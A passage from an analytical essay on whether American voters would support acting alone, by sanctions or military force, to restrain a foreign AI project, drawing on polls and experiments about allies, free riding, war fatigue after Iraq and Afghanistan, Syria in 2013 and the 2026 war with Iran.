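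Two surveys 28 years apart are not enough to show how much each explanation contributes. But the president's party cannot be the whole explanation, because 71 per cent of Democrats opposed acting alone when a Democrat was president. A Democratic president who wanted to enforce AI restraint alone would therefore start with a reluctant party, and might also lose the Republicans who would accept such a policy from Trump. A Republican president could expect support from about half of his party, a quarter of independents and almost no Democrats. On these figures, the president most likely to enforce restraint alone is a Republican who treats the foreign project as a threat to Americans. His policy would be most at risk when a Democrat succeeded him.

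The parties also disagree about acting early, which nearly all enforcement against AI would require. The Reagan Institute asked whether the United States is better off acting decisively and with strength before threats grow, or holding back because decisive action can create bigger problems later. Overall, 46 per cent chose acting and 49 per cent chose holding back. Sixty-four per cent of Republicans chose acting, while 66 per cent of Democrats chose holding back.

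### Three reasons for wanting allies

Voters may want allies for quite different reasons, and a president trying to win them over would need to know which reason matters most.

The most obvious reason for Americans to want allies in a war is that allies contribute money and bases, and some of the soldiers who die may be theirs instead of American. A voter who wants allies for this reason should accept the United States acting alone when it would spend little and lose few soldiers, and should be content if other countries contribute only money, as some did for the Gulf War.

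Another voter may treat allies' agreement as evidence that the danger is real and the plan sensible, because foreign governments have their own intelligence and little reason to flatter an American president. This voter would be satisfied by approval from allies who contributed nothing, but not by a large payment from a government that privately thought the plan was a mistake.

A third voter resents paying for safety that others get free, and the penalty of 15 in the invented example represents that resentment. Political scientists use the term conditional cooperation for a willingness to contribute only if others do too. Experimenters often see it in games where players choose how much of their own money to put into a common pot. Many players give more when they expect the others to give. Some may hold back out of resentment, but a player may also hold back because the pot seems unlikely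 to grow.

These differences would matter in AI policy. If Britain and Japan jointly said that a data centre was dangerous, that might reassure people who want evidence. It would not reassure people worried about the cost, and it could irritate those who object to free riding, because the two governments would have admitted that they benefit from American action.

### Allies as a second opinion

Of the three reasons, experiments best support the idea that allies provide evidence. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) combined survey data with an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. Endorsement by an international institution raised support for using force among people who valued the institution and among people who had no confidence in the president. Grieco and colleagues conclude that the institution gives the public a "second opinion"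 on the president's proposal.

An endorsement does not cover any of an intervention's cost, so a wish to share costs cannot easily explain this result. Respondents may have guessed that countries that approved would also help, which would weaken this argument. But cost does not easily explain the effect among people who distrusted the president, because the intervention would cost the same whoever ordered it.

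Gallup's party figures fit the same explanation. Most Republicans wanted allies when Clinton was president, but only 43 per cent insist on them under a president whom most Republicans trust. Democrats wanted allies under both presidents, as they would if they valued allied approval for its own sake. Governments also act as if other countries' approval mattered apart from their help. A United Nations Security Council resolution authorising force needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, yet governments that want to intervene often make concessions to win all fifteen. The extra votes add no legal authority, but they show that governments with different interests agree.

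A second opinion from allies would probably matter more for AI than for most uses of force. Voters cannot see a training run as they can see tanks crossing a border on television. A president who said that a foreign laboratory was about to build an uncontrollable system would be relying on secret intelligence and on forecasts that experts dispute. Allies with their own AI researchers and spies could check the claim. Their refusal to join would count for less if they had a commercial reason to refuse, as a country selling chipmaking equipment to the laboratory would.

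If voters mainly want an independent check, it may not have to come from allies. A panel of scientists might provide part of it, as might leading members of the opposition party with access to the intelligence. This is an extrapolation, since Grieco and colleagues studied international institutions, but if it holds, it would help a president with a good case and few foreign partners.

*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) comes closest to the situation in which a president might strike an AI project. It reports experiments in American and British opinion polls about a military strike on a country that was building nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy, and others read that it was an otherwise identical autocracy. Support for a strike was substantially lower when the target was a democracy, mainly because respondents saw a fellow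 democracy as less threatening and more immoral to attack. Shared democracy did little to make them expect higher costs or failure.

Tomz and Weeks were explaining why democracies rarely fight each other, so their result concerns the country being attacked, not the countries that join the attack. They found that expected cost is not the main reason voters spare democracies, but this doesn't prove that voters ignore cost. Still, they found that support for a preventive strike depends strongly on threat and morality, and an ally's opinion could inform voters about both. Voters' reluctance to attack democracies would probably protect a reckless laboratory in India or France, but it would not protect an equally dangerous Chinese project.

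### The size of the American share

Brutger and Clark (2021), in *At What Cost?*, tested whether Americans lose enthusiasm for international organisations when they learn how much their country pays. In July 2020 they recruited about 1,875 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and education. Each person read a short text about either the United Nations or the World Bank. The control group read only about the organisation's goals. Others also read about the cost. In the United Nations version, they learned that the United States was the largest contributor and had provided around $10 billion in recent years, about a fifth of the total budget. Others read about American influence instead, such as the veto in the Security Council, and some read about both. Everyone then rated on a five-point scale whether American funding should rise, fall or stay the same.

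Reading about the cost lowered the average answer by 0.155 points, equivalent to 15 or 16 people in every hundred each moving one step towards cuts. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large (p = 0.021). Brutger and Clark also report that 7.5 per cent more respondents wanted the United States to reduce its funding. Reading about influence raised the average by 0.101 points, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.074). People who read about both gave about the same answers as the control group.

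Brutger and Clark found an unexpected difference between left and right that the averages do not show. The table is calculated from their regressions, which assume that effects change evenly across the political scale.

| Respondent's politics | Starting support for funding, compared with extreme liberals | Change after reading about cost | Change after reading about US influence |
|---|---|---|---|
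| Extremely liberal | 0 | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| Midpoint | −0.62 | −0.16 | +0.08 |
| Extremely conservative | −1.25 | +0.22 | +0.36 |

Brutger and Clark predicted that conservatives would mind the cost more, since their politicians complain about it most, but liberals reacted against it and conservatives did not. Conservatives wanted much less funding to begin with, but Brutger and Clark ruled out the possibility that they were too near the bottom of the scale to fall further. Perhaps conservatives had heard for years that the United States pays too much, so they learned nothing from one more sentence about it. If so, voters who already resent free riders would not react much to fresh evidence of free riding, and the people a president could lose are the internationalists who had never thought about the cost.

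The experiment does not show whether respondents disliked the high cost or the unequal one, because they learned at the same moment that the sum was large and that the United States paid the largest share. Respondents who moved towards cuts may have thought $10 billion was a lot of money, or that a fifth of the total was too much for one country out of nearly two hundred. Brutger and Clark also asked how fair the United Nations' decisions were, and reading about the cost did not significantly change the answers. That is only weak evidence against resentment, because a person can think that the United Nations decides fairly and also that Americans pay too much for it. Separating these motives would require an experiment that kept the American payment the same and varied only what other countries paid.

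Fairness did matter to liberals who read about American influence. They thought the organisations less fair, and Brutger and Clark attribute about two-thirds of the influence text's effect on liberals' funding preferences to that judgement. They reject the explanation that liberals simply disliked Trump, then president, having so much influence, because trust and legitimacy should then have produced similar effects, and only fairness did. So liberals were objecting to an arrangement they thought unfair to other countries.

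An international AI inspectorate would divide conservatives and liberals in the same way. If Washington paid most of the costs and held a veto, conservatives would have a reason to fund it and liberals a reason to object. Without the veto, the positions might be reversed. An inspectorate would cost little compared with a war or a lost industry, so the experiment is a better guide to paying for inspectors than to paying for strikes. Real campaigns would also influence people more than a paragraph in a survey. Brutger and Clark consider their own test mild because it did not attribute the information to a politician.

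### Does an absent ally look like a free rider?

YouGov's *Alliances Experiment* (2026) surveyed 1,106 adult citizens between 25 and 27 March, in the fourth week of the war with Iran. It came close to asking whether allies owe the United States their help.

| Share answering yes | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the US need help from allies? | 60% | 66% | 60% | 56% |
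| If the US asked, should allies agree to help? | 52% | 38% | 41% | 78% |
| If allies asked, should the US agree to help? | 64% | 68% | 55% | 73% |

More Americans thought the United States should help its allies than thought its allies should help it, which is not what one would expect from a resentful public. Only Republicans expected more from allies than they would give, and the gap was just five points. Democrats would give much more than they expected, probably because many of them took "help" from allies to mean help with a war they opposed.

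A small experiment in the YouGov survey supports this reading. A random half of the respondents answered questions about Iran before the questions about allies, and the other half answered questions about Ukraine first. In the Iran-first half, 23 per cent said that allies should refuse an American request, against 14 per cent in the Ukraine-first half. The shares saying that allies should agree were 49 and 55 per cent respectively. With about 550 people in each half, the nine-point difference is probably real, but the six-point difference could be chance. A reminder of a disputed war apparently made some Americans more willing to excuse allies who stay out. Two-thirds also said that countries should stick to their values even if that meant refusing an ally's request for aid.

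So whether an ally's refusal to join seems unfair depends partly on what people think of the cause. Americans who believed that an AI project was dangerous would see a Japanese refusal to help as free riding, while those who doubted it might take the refusal as evidence that they were right. Resentment would then be strongest among the people who already backed the policy, and they have the best reason to tolerate the free riding. These surveys can't show whether they would tolerate it for years, because each measured opinion only once and none followed the same people through several years of paying.

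Americans also disagree about who is leading on military aid to Ukraine. In the YouGov survey, 28 per cent thought European allies were taking more of a lead, 24 per cent named the United States, 16 per cent said both equally, and the rest were unsure. Although large American aid packages had stopped by then, 41 per cent of Republicans thought the United States was leading, and only 13 per cent named the Europeans. Among Democrats, 16 per cent named the United States and 46 per cent the Europeans. If allies joined in restraining AI, many of the voters who had demanded that they do so might not notice.

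Americans are not especially impressed to hear that allies are paying more. The Reagan Institute tested five arguments for staying in NATO, and the least persuasive was that members had recently raised their defence spending at American insistence, which persuaded 60 per cent of respondents. Among people who wanted to leave the alliance, it was again the weakest argument, at 60 per cent, while 68 per cent were persuaded by the allies' control of Arctic territory and the same share by their value to American arms production. If free riding had been the main grievance of those who wanted to leave, the news that it was ending should have persuaded more of them. The gaps are modest, though, and some respondents may not have believed the claim or may have thought the increases came too late.

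People can support leaving an alliance and still want to defend its members. In the same survey, 56 per cent of Republicans supported leaving NATO, but 71 per cent of them, after being reminded of the treaty promise, said that the United States should respond with military force if an ally were attacked. Far fewer Republicans had chosen withdrawal in Gallup's February poll, which also offered the option of reducing the commitment and was taken before the quarrel with the allies over Iran. Support for keeping the promise is lower when people can say that they are unsure. YouGov's *International Institutions* (2026) found in April that 55 per cent would maintain the commitment to defend NATO allies, 17 per cent would not, and 28 per cent did not know.

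Some Americans, mostly Republicans, therefore do resent free riders, but there is little evidence that this resentment makes people refuse a policy they otherwise want. The desire for a second opinion has better experimental support. The evidence on the wish to share costs falls between the two, because people clearly react to large bills, but no experiment has isolated their reaction to paying more than others.

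### Whether the climate experiments carry over

Climate change looks like a good test of conditional cooperation, because every country benefits when one cuts its emissions. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) studied opinion in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for what they call intrinsic reciprocity, in which a country limits its fossil fuel use if and only if others do. But they found significant support for extrinsic reciprocity, which means enforcing cooperation by linking climate to other issues, for instance by imposing economic sanctions on countries that pollute.

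Low support for matching other countries' cuts does not show that people will make cuts alone. Someone may reject matching because they want cuts whatever other countries do, or because they want no cuts at all. Some researchers have found that publics support costly climate policy more when many countries take part, because the policy seems both fairer and more likely to work. Others have found that what other countries do matters little compared with domestic politics.

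The support for linking issues matters because a country enforcing AI limits alone could punish free riders instead of giving up. The United States could make access to its chips or its market depend on joining an AI agreement, much as Congress used arms sales to collect the Gulf War pledges. But Americans would argue about which penalties to use. The Reagan Institute found the public almost evenly split on tariffs as a foreign policy tool, with 73 per cent of Republicans in favour and 74 per cent of Democrats opposed.

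Conditional promises may also fail to persuade foreigners. For *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries to see how one government's pledges affect opinion elsewhere. Only unconditional pledges raised foreign public support for ambitious policy. A president who offered to restrain American AI only if others did the same might avoid being called naive, but this evidence suggests he would do little to move voters in Europe or Asia. Foreign public opinion matters less where citizens have little say over policy, as in China.

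The climate results are a poor guide to the use of force. Emission cuts impose small costs on many people over decades, and a government can adjust the cuts each year. A strike can kill people within hours and bring retaliation that voters never approved. Scientists in nearly every country also agree on the basic facts of climate change, so an American who accepts those facts does not need the Japanese government to confirm them. This may be part of why some studies find that foreign participation matters so little. No comparable agreement exists about whether a particular AI project could escape control.

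Export controls resemble climate policy more closely. Each withheld shipment of chips slows the buyer a little, just as each tonne of carbon not burned helps a little, even if other countries do nothing. But other countries can weaken both policies, because factories can move to places without carbon limits and foreign suppliers can make the chip sales that American firms give up. An American who supports emission cuts despite this might also accept chip controls, though the controls could boost a rival's own chip industry, a risk with no equivalent in climate policy.

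Climate research applies least well to a race with a rival. American emission cuts still do some good if China burns more coal, but slowing American AI could do no good at all if China then built the dangerous system first. A voter who believed the race table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute would refuse to slow down without China, but might feel no resentment and could consistently support cutting American emissions even if China did not cut its own.

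## How far did Iraq and Afghanistan reduce the willingness to fight?

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq are better evidence than single polls of how long Americans will keep supporting an expensive policy, because Gallup repeatedly asked whether each war was a mistake as deaths and spending rose. Britain and other allies sent troops to both wars, but the United States sent by far the largest force.

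### What the wars cost

The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001, a month after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, and Iraq in March 2003. The war in Afghanistan killed more than 2,400 American service members and injured more than 20,000, according to Gallup's *A Year After Withdrawal, 50% Call Afghanistan War a Mistake* (2022). About 4,500 American service members died in Iraq.

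*Human and Budgetary Costs to Date of the U.S. War in Afghanistan*, from Brown University's Costs of War Project, estimates that by 2022 the United States had spent $2.313 trillion on that war, including operations in Pakistan, and that the fighting had killed 243,000 people. For Iraq and Syria, Crawford (2023), in *Blood and Treasure*, expects more than half a million deaths and $2.89 trillion in spending. The two dollar figures are not directly comparable, because Crawford's includes decades of future care for veterans and the Afghan figure does not.

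The United States spent or committed more than $8 trillion on all its wars after 2001, and borrowed most of it, according to the Costs of War Project's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026). Borrowing spared voters a war tax, so they judged the wars mainly on other grounds. A government could also borrow to pay for strikes on AI projects, but borrowing could not prevent the immediate harm from a slower AI industry or lost chip sales.

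### How opinion turned

The table gives the share of Americans who told Gallup that sending troops was a mistake. The 2003 figure comes from The Week's *Why can't Americans make up their minds about the Iraq war?*

| Year | Iraq was a mistake | Afghanistan was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | – | 9% |
| 2003, just after the invasion | 23% | – |
| 2004 | 54% | 25% |
| 2008 | 63% | just over 30% |
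| 2014 | 57% | 49% |
| 2015 | 51% | 42% |
| 2022 | – | 50% |

A majority of Americans had turned against the Iraq war within 15 months. Gallup's *Fewer in U.S. View Iraq, Afghanistan Wars as Mistakes* (2015) notes that opinion turned faster than it had over Vietnam. No clear majority ever called the Afghanistan war a mistake, even after 20 years and a chaotic withdrawal. The most likely reason is that it was a response to an attack on American soil.

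But Gallup's question is about starting a war, and people can think that was right and still want to stop. By 2012 most Americans wanted to withdraw from Afghanistan, though fewer than half thought that going in had been a mistake. AP-NORC's *Most Americans say the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were not worth* (2021) reports a poll by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, taken as Kabul fell, in which only 35 per cent said the war in Afghanistan had been worth fighting. A year later 46 per cent still told Gallup that going in had not been a mistake. Some Americans evidently thought the cause was good but the war was not worth fighting.

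Poll support for continuing a war also depends heavily on how the question is worded, so a president and his critics can usually each find a poll that supports them. *The Iraq Syndrome* (Mueller 2005) compares two polls from August 2005. In one, 54 per cent wanted to keep forces in Iraq until order returned rather than leave to avoid casualties. In the other, only 36 per cent wanted to keep a large force there until Iraq had a stable government rather than bring most troops home within a year.

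Americans soon divided by party over the war in Afghanistan. In early 2002, 93 per cent said that sending troops there was not a mistake. By 2004, 41 per cent of Democrats called it a mistake, compared with 11 per cent of Republicans, according to Gallup. A frightening AI incident might similarly unite the country behind enforcement, but on this precedent the unity would not last one presidential term.

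### Why support for a war falls

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks support for a war falls as American casualties accumulate. In his earlier work on Korea and Vietnam, he estimated that it dropped by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties grew tenfold. By that estimate, support falls as much when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Each early casualty reduces support more than a later one because reluctant supporters leave first, and those who remain are harder to sway.

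Mueller explains support for a war by its stakes as well as its casualties. By early 2005 about 1,500 Americans had died in combat in Iraq, and the share calling the war a mistake was about the same as for Vietnam in early 1968, when nearly 20,000 had died. He attributes the difference to the lower stakes in Iraq, where Americans had expected to find weapons of mass destruction and there were none. If the tenfold rule held for both wars, the thirteenfold difference in deaths implies that the lower stakes reduced support for the Iraq war by about 17 points.

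In Mueller's account, deaths among foreigners have little effect on American support for a war. He observes that by some estimates at least 100,000 Iraqis had already been killed without much change in American opinion. He also thinks that presidential speeches achieve little and that good news raises support only temporarily, as the capture of Saddam Hussein did.

If his theory holds for AI, public support for sabotage and for missile strikes that kill no Americans would have little reason to erode. Support would fall quickly if retaliation killed Americans, because the first few hundred casualties matter so much. The fate of the Iraq war's justification points to another risk. After a strike on a data centre, nobody could prove that the system inside would have been dangerous, and many voters might conclude that it never was.

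In *Success Matters*, a study of the Iraq war, Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler disagree with Mueller about what people are reacting to. They argue that Americans will tolerate casualties if they think the war is right and will succeed, and that the expectation of success matters more. The public can accept mounting losses without a quick victory, as long as events have not convinced it that eventual success is impossible.

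Mueller replies that Americans can live with defeat. Ronald Reagan withdrew from Lebanon in 1984 after a bomb killed 241 Americans, and he easily won re-election that year. Voters had largely forgotten Bill Clinton's withdrawal from Somalia by the next election. Another difficulty is that people who already dislike a war have a reason to say it will fail, so a poll linking pessimism with opposition cannot easily show which came first.

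Gallup's figures do not clearly support either theory. American reinforcements helped to reduce the violence in Iraq from 2007, yet the share of Americans calling the war a mistake peaked in 2008, which fits Mueller's theory better. But the share fell to 51 per cent in 2015, while the extremist group Islamic State was overrunning parts of Iraq, and neither theory predicts that fall.

Success in a campaign against AI projects would be exceptionally hard to see, because it would mean that a disaster had not happened. Satellite photographs could show a ruined building but not whether someone had copied the model and moved it elsewhere. The policy might keep public support for a while, because the public would have no proof of failure either. A second strike on the same programme would be more awkward, since it would suggest that the first had not worked. If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler are right,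 support would fall with each further strike, even if no American died.

Bruce Jentleson's theory is that public support for a war depends on its purpose. Jentleson and Britton (1998) tested this on cases from after the Cold War in *Still Pretty Prudent* and found that the main objective best explained how much Americans supported using force. They compared three objectives: restraining another country's foreign policy, changing its internal politics, and humanitarian intervention. Americans are readier to stop an aggressor than to remake a government. Iraq moved from the popular category to the unpopular one when no weapons of mass destruction were found and the mission became building a democracy.

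Jentleson's theory predicts reasonable support at the start for using force to stop an AI project, because that looks like restraint. Support could weaken because a laboratory that has attacked nobody is not an obvious aggressor, or because the president concluded that only a new government would keep it shut. A war to replace a government is the kind Americans like least.

The theories differ most in their predictions about a long campaign in which no Americans die and there are no visible results. Mueller's account suggests that Americans would tolerate it, while *Success Matters* suggests that they would lose patience. The drone war offers some evidence about which is right, but the Syrian case shows that a president can lose public support before using any force.

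### Syria, 2013

In August 2012 Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack outside Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the US government's count. Obama decided to punish the Syrian government with limited air strikes. On 29 August Britain's House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorise the strikes, although he said he had the power to order them himself.

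A Senate committee voted 10 to 7 for a resolution authorizing military action against Syria for 60 days, with one 30-day extension and no ground troops for combat. But opposition was growing in the wider Congress, and it became clear that the House would probably refuse. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The next day Obama asked Congress to postpone the vote, and neither house ever held one.

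Public support for Obama's proposed air strikes on Syria was low from the beginning. In Pew Research Center polls taken about a week apart, support stayed at 28 or 29 per cent while opposition rose from 48 to 63 per cent. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 40 to 70 per cent.

Iraq was an obvious reason for Americans to oppose strikes on Syria in 2013. That March, Gallup's *On 10th Anniversary, 53% in U.S. See Iraq War as Mistake* (2013) had found that a majority still thought the war was a mistake, and now their government was again asking them to act on a claim about weapons of mass destruction in an Arab country. Pew's first poll found that 61 per cent expected strikes to lead to a long-term military commitment, and only 33 per cent thought they would discourage the use of chemical weapons. These doubts about success fit the prediction of *Success Matters* well. Mueller's casualty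 count explains little, since no American had died, but his idea of an "Iraq syndrome", an aversion to repeating the experience, does help.

In April 2017, after another sarin attack, Donald Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base without asking Congress. In polls for the Washington Post and ABC News, 86 per cent of Republicans supported Trump's strike, compared with 22 per cent who had supported the strikes Obama proposed in 2013. Support among Democrats was 38 per cent in 2013 and 37 per cent in 2017. Weariness from Iraq and Afghanistan cannot explain why Republicans opposed strikes in 2013 but supported one in 2017. Much of their opposition in 2013 must have been to Obama himself, though it also helped Trump that the public was judging a strike that was already over and had killed no Americans.

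A president planning to strike an AI project could cynically conclude that he should act first and seek approval later. The open debate over Syria gave opponents ten days to describe everything that might go wrong, and with AI the list would be longer. Obama's threat still helped get Syria to surrender about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical agents by the middle of 2014, but the chemical attack in 2017 showed that Syria had kept or rebuilt some capacity. An AI developer could hide a copy of a model more easily than Syria could hide sarin.

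### Force without ground armies

Presidents kept using force throughout the years in which most Americans regretted the Iraq war, but they changed their methods. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London news organisation, counted 563 strikes, mostly by drones, in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under Obama, compared with 57 under George W. Bush. Special forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The Costs of War Project found that by 2023 the United States had counterterrorism operations or related civilian programmes in at least 78 countries, more than most Americans realise.

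The drone war comes closest to the disputed case, because it lasted more than a decade, cost very few American lives and never produced a clear victory. In 2015, Pew found that 58 per cent of Americans still approved of drone strikes on extremists abroad, while 35 per cent disapproved. That supports Mueller over *Success Matters*, at least for a campaign that most people rarely think about. It also fits Jentleson's view, since the targets were groups that wanted to attack Americans.

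Libya is harder to classify. In 2011 the United States joined a seven-month NATO air campaign that helped rebels to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. *Iraq Syndrome Redux* (Mueller 2014) treats the "timorous" American role, which critics called leading from behind, as a symptom of the Iraq syndrome. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, lists the war as evidence that Obama intervened more than he had promised, under pressure from an elite keener on intervention than the public. Both descriptions are fair, because Iraq influenced how Obama fought in Libya but did not stop him from fighting. In a March 2026 poll reported by Draeger, only 24 per cent of voters thought the Libyan war had been right, and 43 per cent thought it wrong. An operation in which almost no Americans die can still become unpopular, but by then it is over.

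The campaign against Islamic State, which began in Iraq in August 2014 and spread to Syria after the group beheaded two American journalists, further tested Americans' willingness to fight. *Something in the Air*, written during that campaign, found that majorities opposed sending ground troops and concluded that public support depended on relatively cheap attacks from a distance. The Center for International Policy, a Washington research group, warned that support for the bombing would waver if the mission grew or failed to show real progress.

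The mission did grow. Obama had withdrawn every soldier from Iraq in 2011, but by June 2015 he had sent 3,550 troops there, according to Gallup. Pew found that approval of the campaign rose from 57 to 63 per cent between October 2014 and February 2015, and that support for using ground troops rose from 39 to 47 per cent. Anger at a visible enemy could evidently overcome a good deal of war fatigue, though the force was a small fraction of the roughly 170,000 American troops in Iraq in 2007.

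These campaigns are a seriously limited guide to AI because their targets were militias and weak governments that could do little to the United States in return, whereas China could retaliate severely. Americans have tolerated the use of force for long periods when it brought them few losses, but nobody has tested whether they would tolerate a method that brings few losses only until the other side retaliates.

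Fatigue with ground wars can also weaken support for smaller commitments. Mueller notes that after Vietnam, Congress hampered even modest anticommunist ventures in Africa and, to a lesser extent, Latin America. He predicted that Iraq would similarly discredit acting alone and preventive war. Polls from 2025 provide a check on his prediction about preventive war.

### What remained acceptable before the war with Iran

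*Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively* (Dong, Smeltz and El Baz) reports a July 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research institute. Half the sample answered general questions about when to use US troops, and the other half answered questions about particular countries.

| Use of US troops | In favour |
|---|---|
| General: defend American territory | 94% |
| General: defend allies | 81% |
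| General: stop countries from getting nuclear weapons | 72% |
| General: stop countries from supporting terrorist groups | 69% |
| General: expand American territory | 21% |
| Particular: Russia invades a NATO ally like Poland | 62% |
| Particular: North Korea attacks South Korea | 52% |
| Particular: China invades Taiwan | 41% |

Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is the closest of these to stopping an AI project, and support for it had not fallen from its 2018 level of 70 per cent. Mueller's prediction about preventive war therefore failed, at least for general principles. Dong and colleagues think Trump's bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites a month before the survey may have influenced Republicans, whose support rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

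However, the general figure of 72 per cent for preventive action is too optimistic. Support for defending "allies" was 81 per cent, but it was 19 to 40 points lower when the question named the ally and the attacker. If naming a target reduced support for preventive action by the same amount, it would fall to between 32 and 53 per cent. This calculation is crude, but it is a better starting point than the general figure for estimating support for a strike on a Chinese laboratory. The result for Taiwan suggests that support for a conflict with China would be near the bottom of the range.

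Some military actions that a government calls preventive are unpopular. In November 2025 only 29 per cent supported Trump's strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, and 51 per cent opposed them, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Dong and colleagues cite. They also cite a CBS News/YouGov poll from the same month in which 70 per cent opposed military action in Venezuela and only 13 per cent considered the country a major threat. Trump still sent forces to capture Nicolás Maduro weeks later. By March 2026 voters were evenly split on the capture, with 43 per cent on each side, according to Draeger. The two Venezuela polls asked different questions of different samples, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a quick operation seems to have won over some people who had opposed it in advance.

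The operations that included Maduro's capture cost more than $4.7 billion in a year, according to Transform Defence's *Reflecting on 25 years of forever wars post 9/11* (2026). A president could pay for many such operations before the total approached the cost of the Iraq war.

The last useful poll before the war with Iran, AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026), found that 80 per cent of adults were at least moderately concerned that Iran's nuclear programme directly threatened the United States, including 48 per cent who were very or extremely concerned. But 56 per cent had little or no trust in Trump's judgement about using force abroad. Many Americans must therefore have believed in the danger without trusting the president to decide how to deal with it. A president warning about an AI system would probably start with less agreement about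 the danger, because it is less familiar than the danger of nuclear weapons.

On this evidence, Iraq and Afghanistan left Americans unwilling to fight long ground wars, especially to remake a government, but still willing to use force. They have since accepted or ignored years of drone strikes, raids and bombing, and most still approve in principle of stopping dangerous weapons before an enemy has them. War fatigue would therefore probably not prevent a president from sabotaging or bombing an AI project, and would not by itself stop him from doing it again. The war with Iran, which began days after the AP-NORC poll, is a harder test because Iran could hit back.

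Americans would again resist using force if restraining AI required soldiers on the ground. A government cannot confirm by bombing that nobody has kept a copy of a model. If it wanted certainty, it might have to send people to search buildings, question researchers and stay. The Iraq war began with a similar demand for certainty about hidden weapons. An AI campaign that reached that stage would require the kind of long ground deployment that Americans have been least willing to support since 2004.

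## What does the 2026 war with Iran show?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, after talks in Geneva failed to settle a dispute over its nuclear programme. President Trump repeatedly justified the war by saying that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon. The war is the closest recent case of a country bearing the burden of stopping a rival's weapons programme with little help. By December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, about six in ten midterm voters had called the war the wrong decision, and Trump's party had lost both houses of Congress.

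### From bombing to blockade

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran retaliated against American forces and the energy facilities of US allies in the region. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the channel out of the Persian Gulf that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that took effect on 8 April (Alacaci, 2026), but the strait stayed largely closed, and by mid-April the US Navy was enforcing its own blockade.

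On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that would reopen the shipping lanes and ease American economic pressure on Iran. Oil prices fell quickly, according to a Reuters report in News Times (2026). But the two governments disagreed about who controlled the strait, and the deal soon unravelled (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). In July the two countries fought for almost two weeks. The United States hit military and commercial sites, and Iran hit American bases and killed more US service members. By late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the deal on its original terms and preferred economic pressure. Talks at the UN General Assembly in September produced no agreement.

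Since then both sides have continued the conflict, but less intensely than in the spring. As of 3 December, the US military said that its blockade had redirected 163 commercial vessels, and Iran claimed that another tanker had hit a mine, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. The US military also says it has protected more than 4,000 commercial ships passing through the strait, according to *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a newsletter that collects reports on the crisis. But a British monitoring agency counted 17 attacks on ships there between 1 and 25 November. Iran's foreign ministry says the strait can be safe again quickly if Washington lifts the blockade and sanctions.

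The war began over nuclear weapons but has become mainly a contest over the Strait of Hormuz, which was open when the fighting started. Public priorities shifted too. In the Reagan Institute's November survey, 65 per cent called the free flow of oil through the strait extremely or very important, and 57 per cent said the same of permanently ending Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The aim of a campaign against an AI project could change in the same way. If the target country retaliated by cutting off chips or minerals, restoring that trade could become the main purpose, and voters might forget about the AI project.

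### The allies refuse

In the third week of the war, Trump asked other countries to send warships to reopen the strait. He expected them to agree, since many depended on Gulf oil more than the United States did and also wanted to keep Iran from getting a bomb. NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and China all declined.

Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said on 16 March that the war was "not our war". According to *Trump slams Nato allies for refusing to join Strait of Hormuz mission* (Abdalla, 2026), a spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain's priorities included protecting its people in the region and staying out of a wider war. Kaja Kallas, the European Union's top diplomat, complained that Washington had not consulted Europe and that nobody there knew the war's objectives. President Emmanuel Macron offered French help in securing the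 strait, but only through a mission separate from the war. The day before, Trump had predicted that Macron would probably help and had rated him eight out of ten.

On 17 March Trump replied on social media that the United States no longer needed or wanted help from NATO, Japan, Australia or South Korea, and never had. "We don't need any help, actually," he told reporters at the White House, according to an Associated Press report in Japan Today. But he was plainly angry that the allies had accepted American protection and billions of dollars for Ukraine and then done nothing in return. He said they could at least have sent a couple of minesweepers, which would not have cost much. Asked whether he might leave NATO, he said it was something to think about and that he did not need Congress to do it, although a 2023 law requires congressional approval. He added that he had nothing in mind at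 the moment.

This was a blunter version of Mansfield and Nunn's free-rider complaint, but it fits the facts less well. NATO is a defensive alliance, and the United States had attacked first. The allies have invoked the mutual-defence clause only once, in support of the United States after the attacks of September 2001. They then sent thousands of troops to Afghanistan, and some lost more soldiers in proportion to population than the Americans did.

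The refusals also had several causes unrelated to saving money. Experts told Abdalla that European governments doubted the legal basis for the war, saw no clear plan for opening the strait, and wanted to rebuild weapons stocks depleted by aid to Ukraine. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a Washington research group that favours military restraint, said that governments normally build a coalition before a war, not afterwards. The experiments on acting alone suggest that many Americans want allies as a second opinion, and in this case the allies' opinion was unfavourable.

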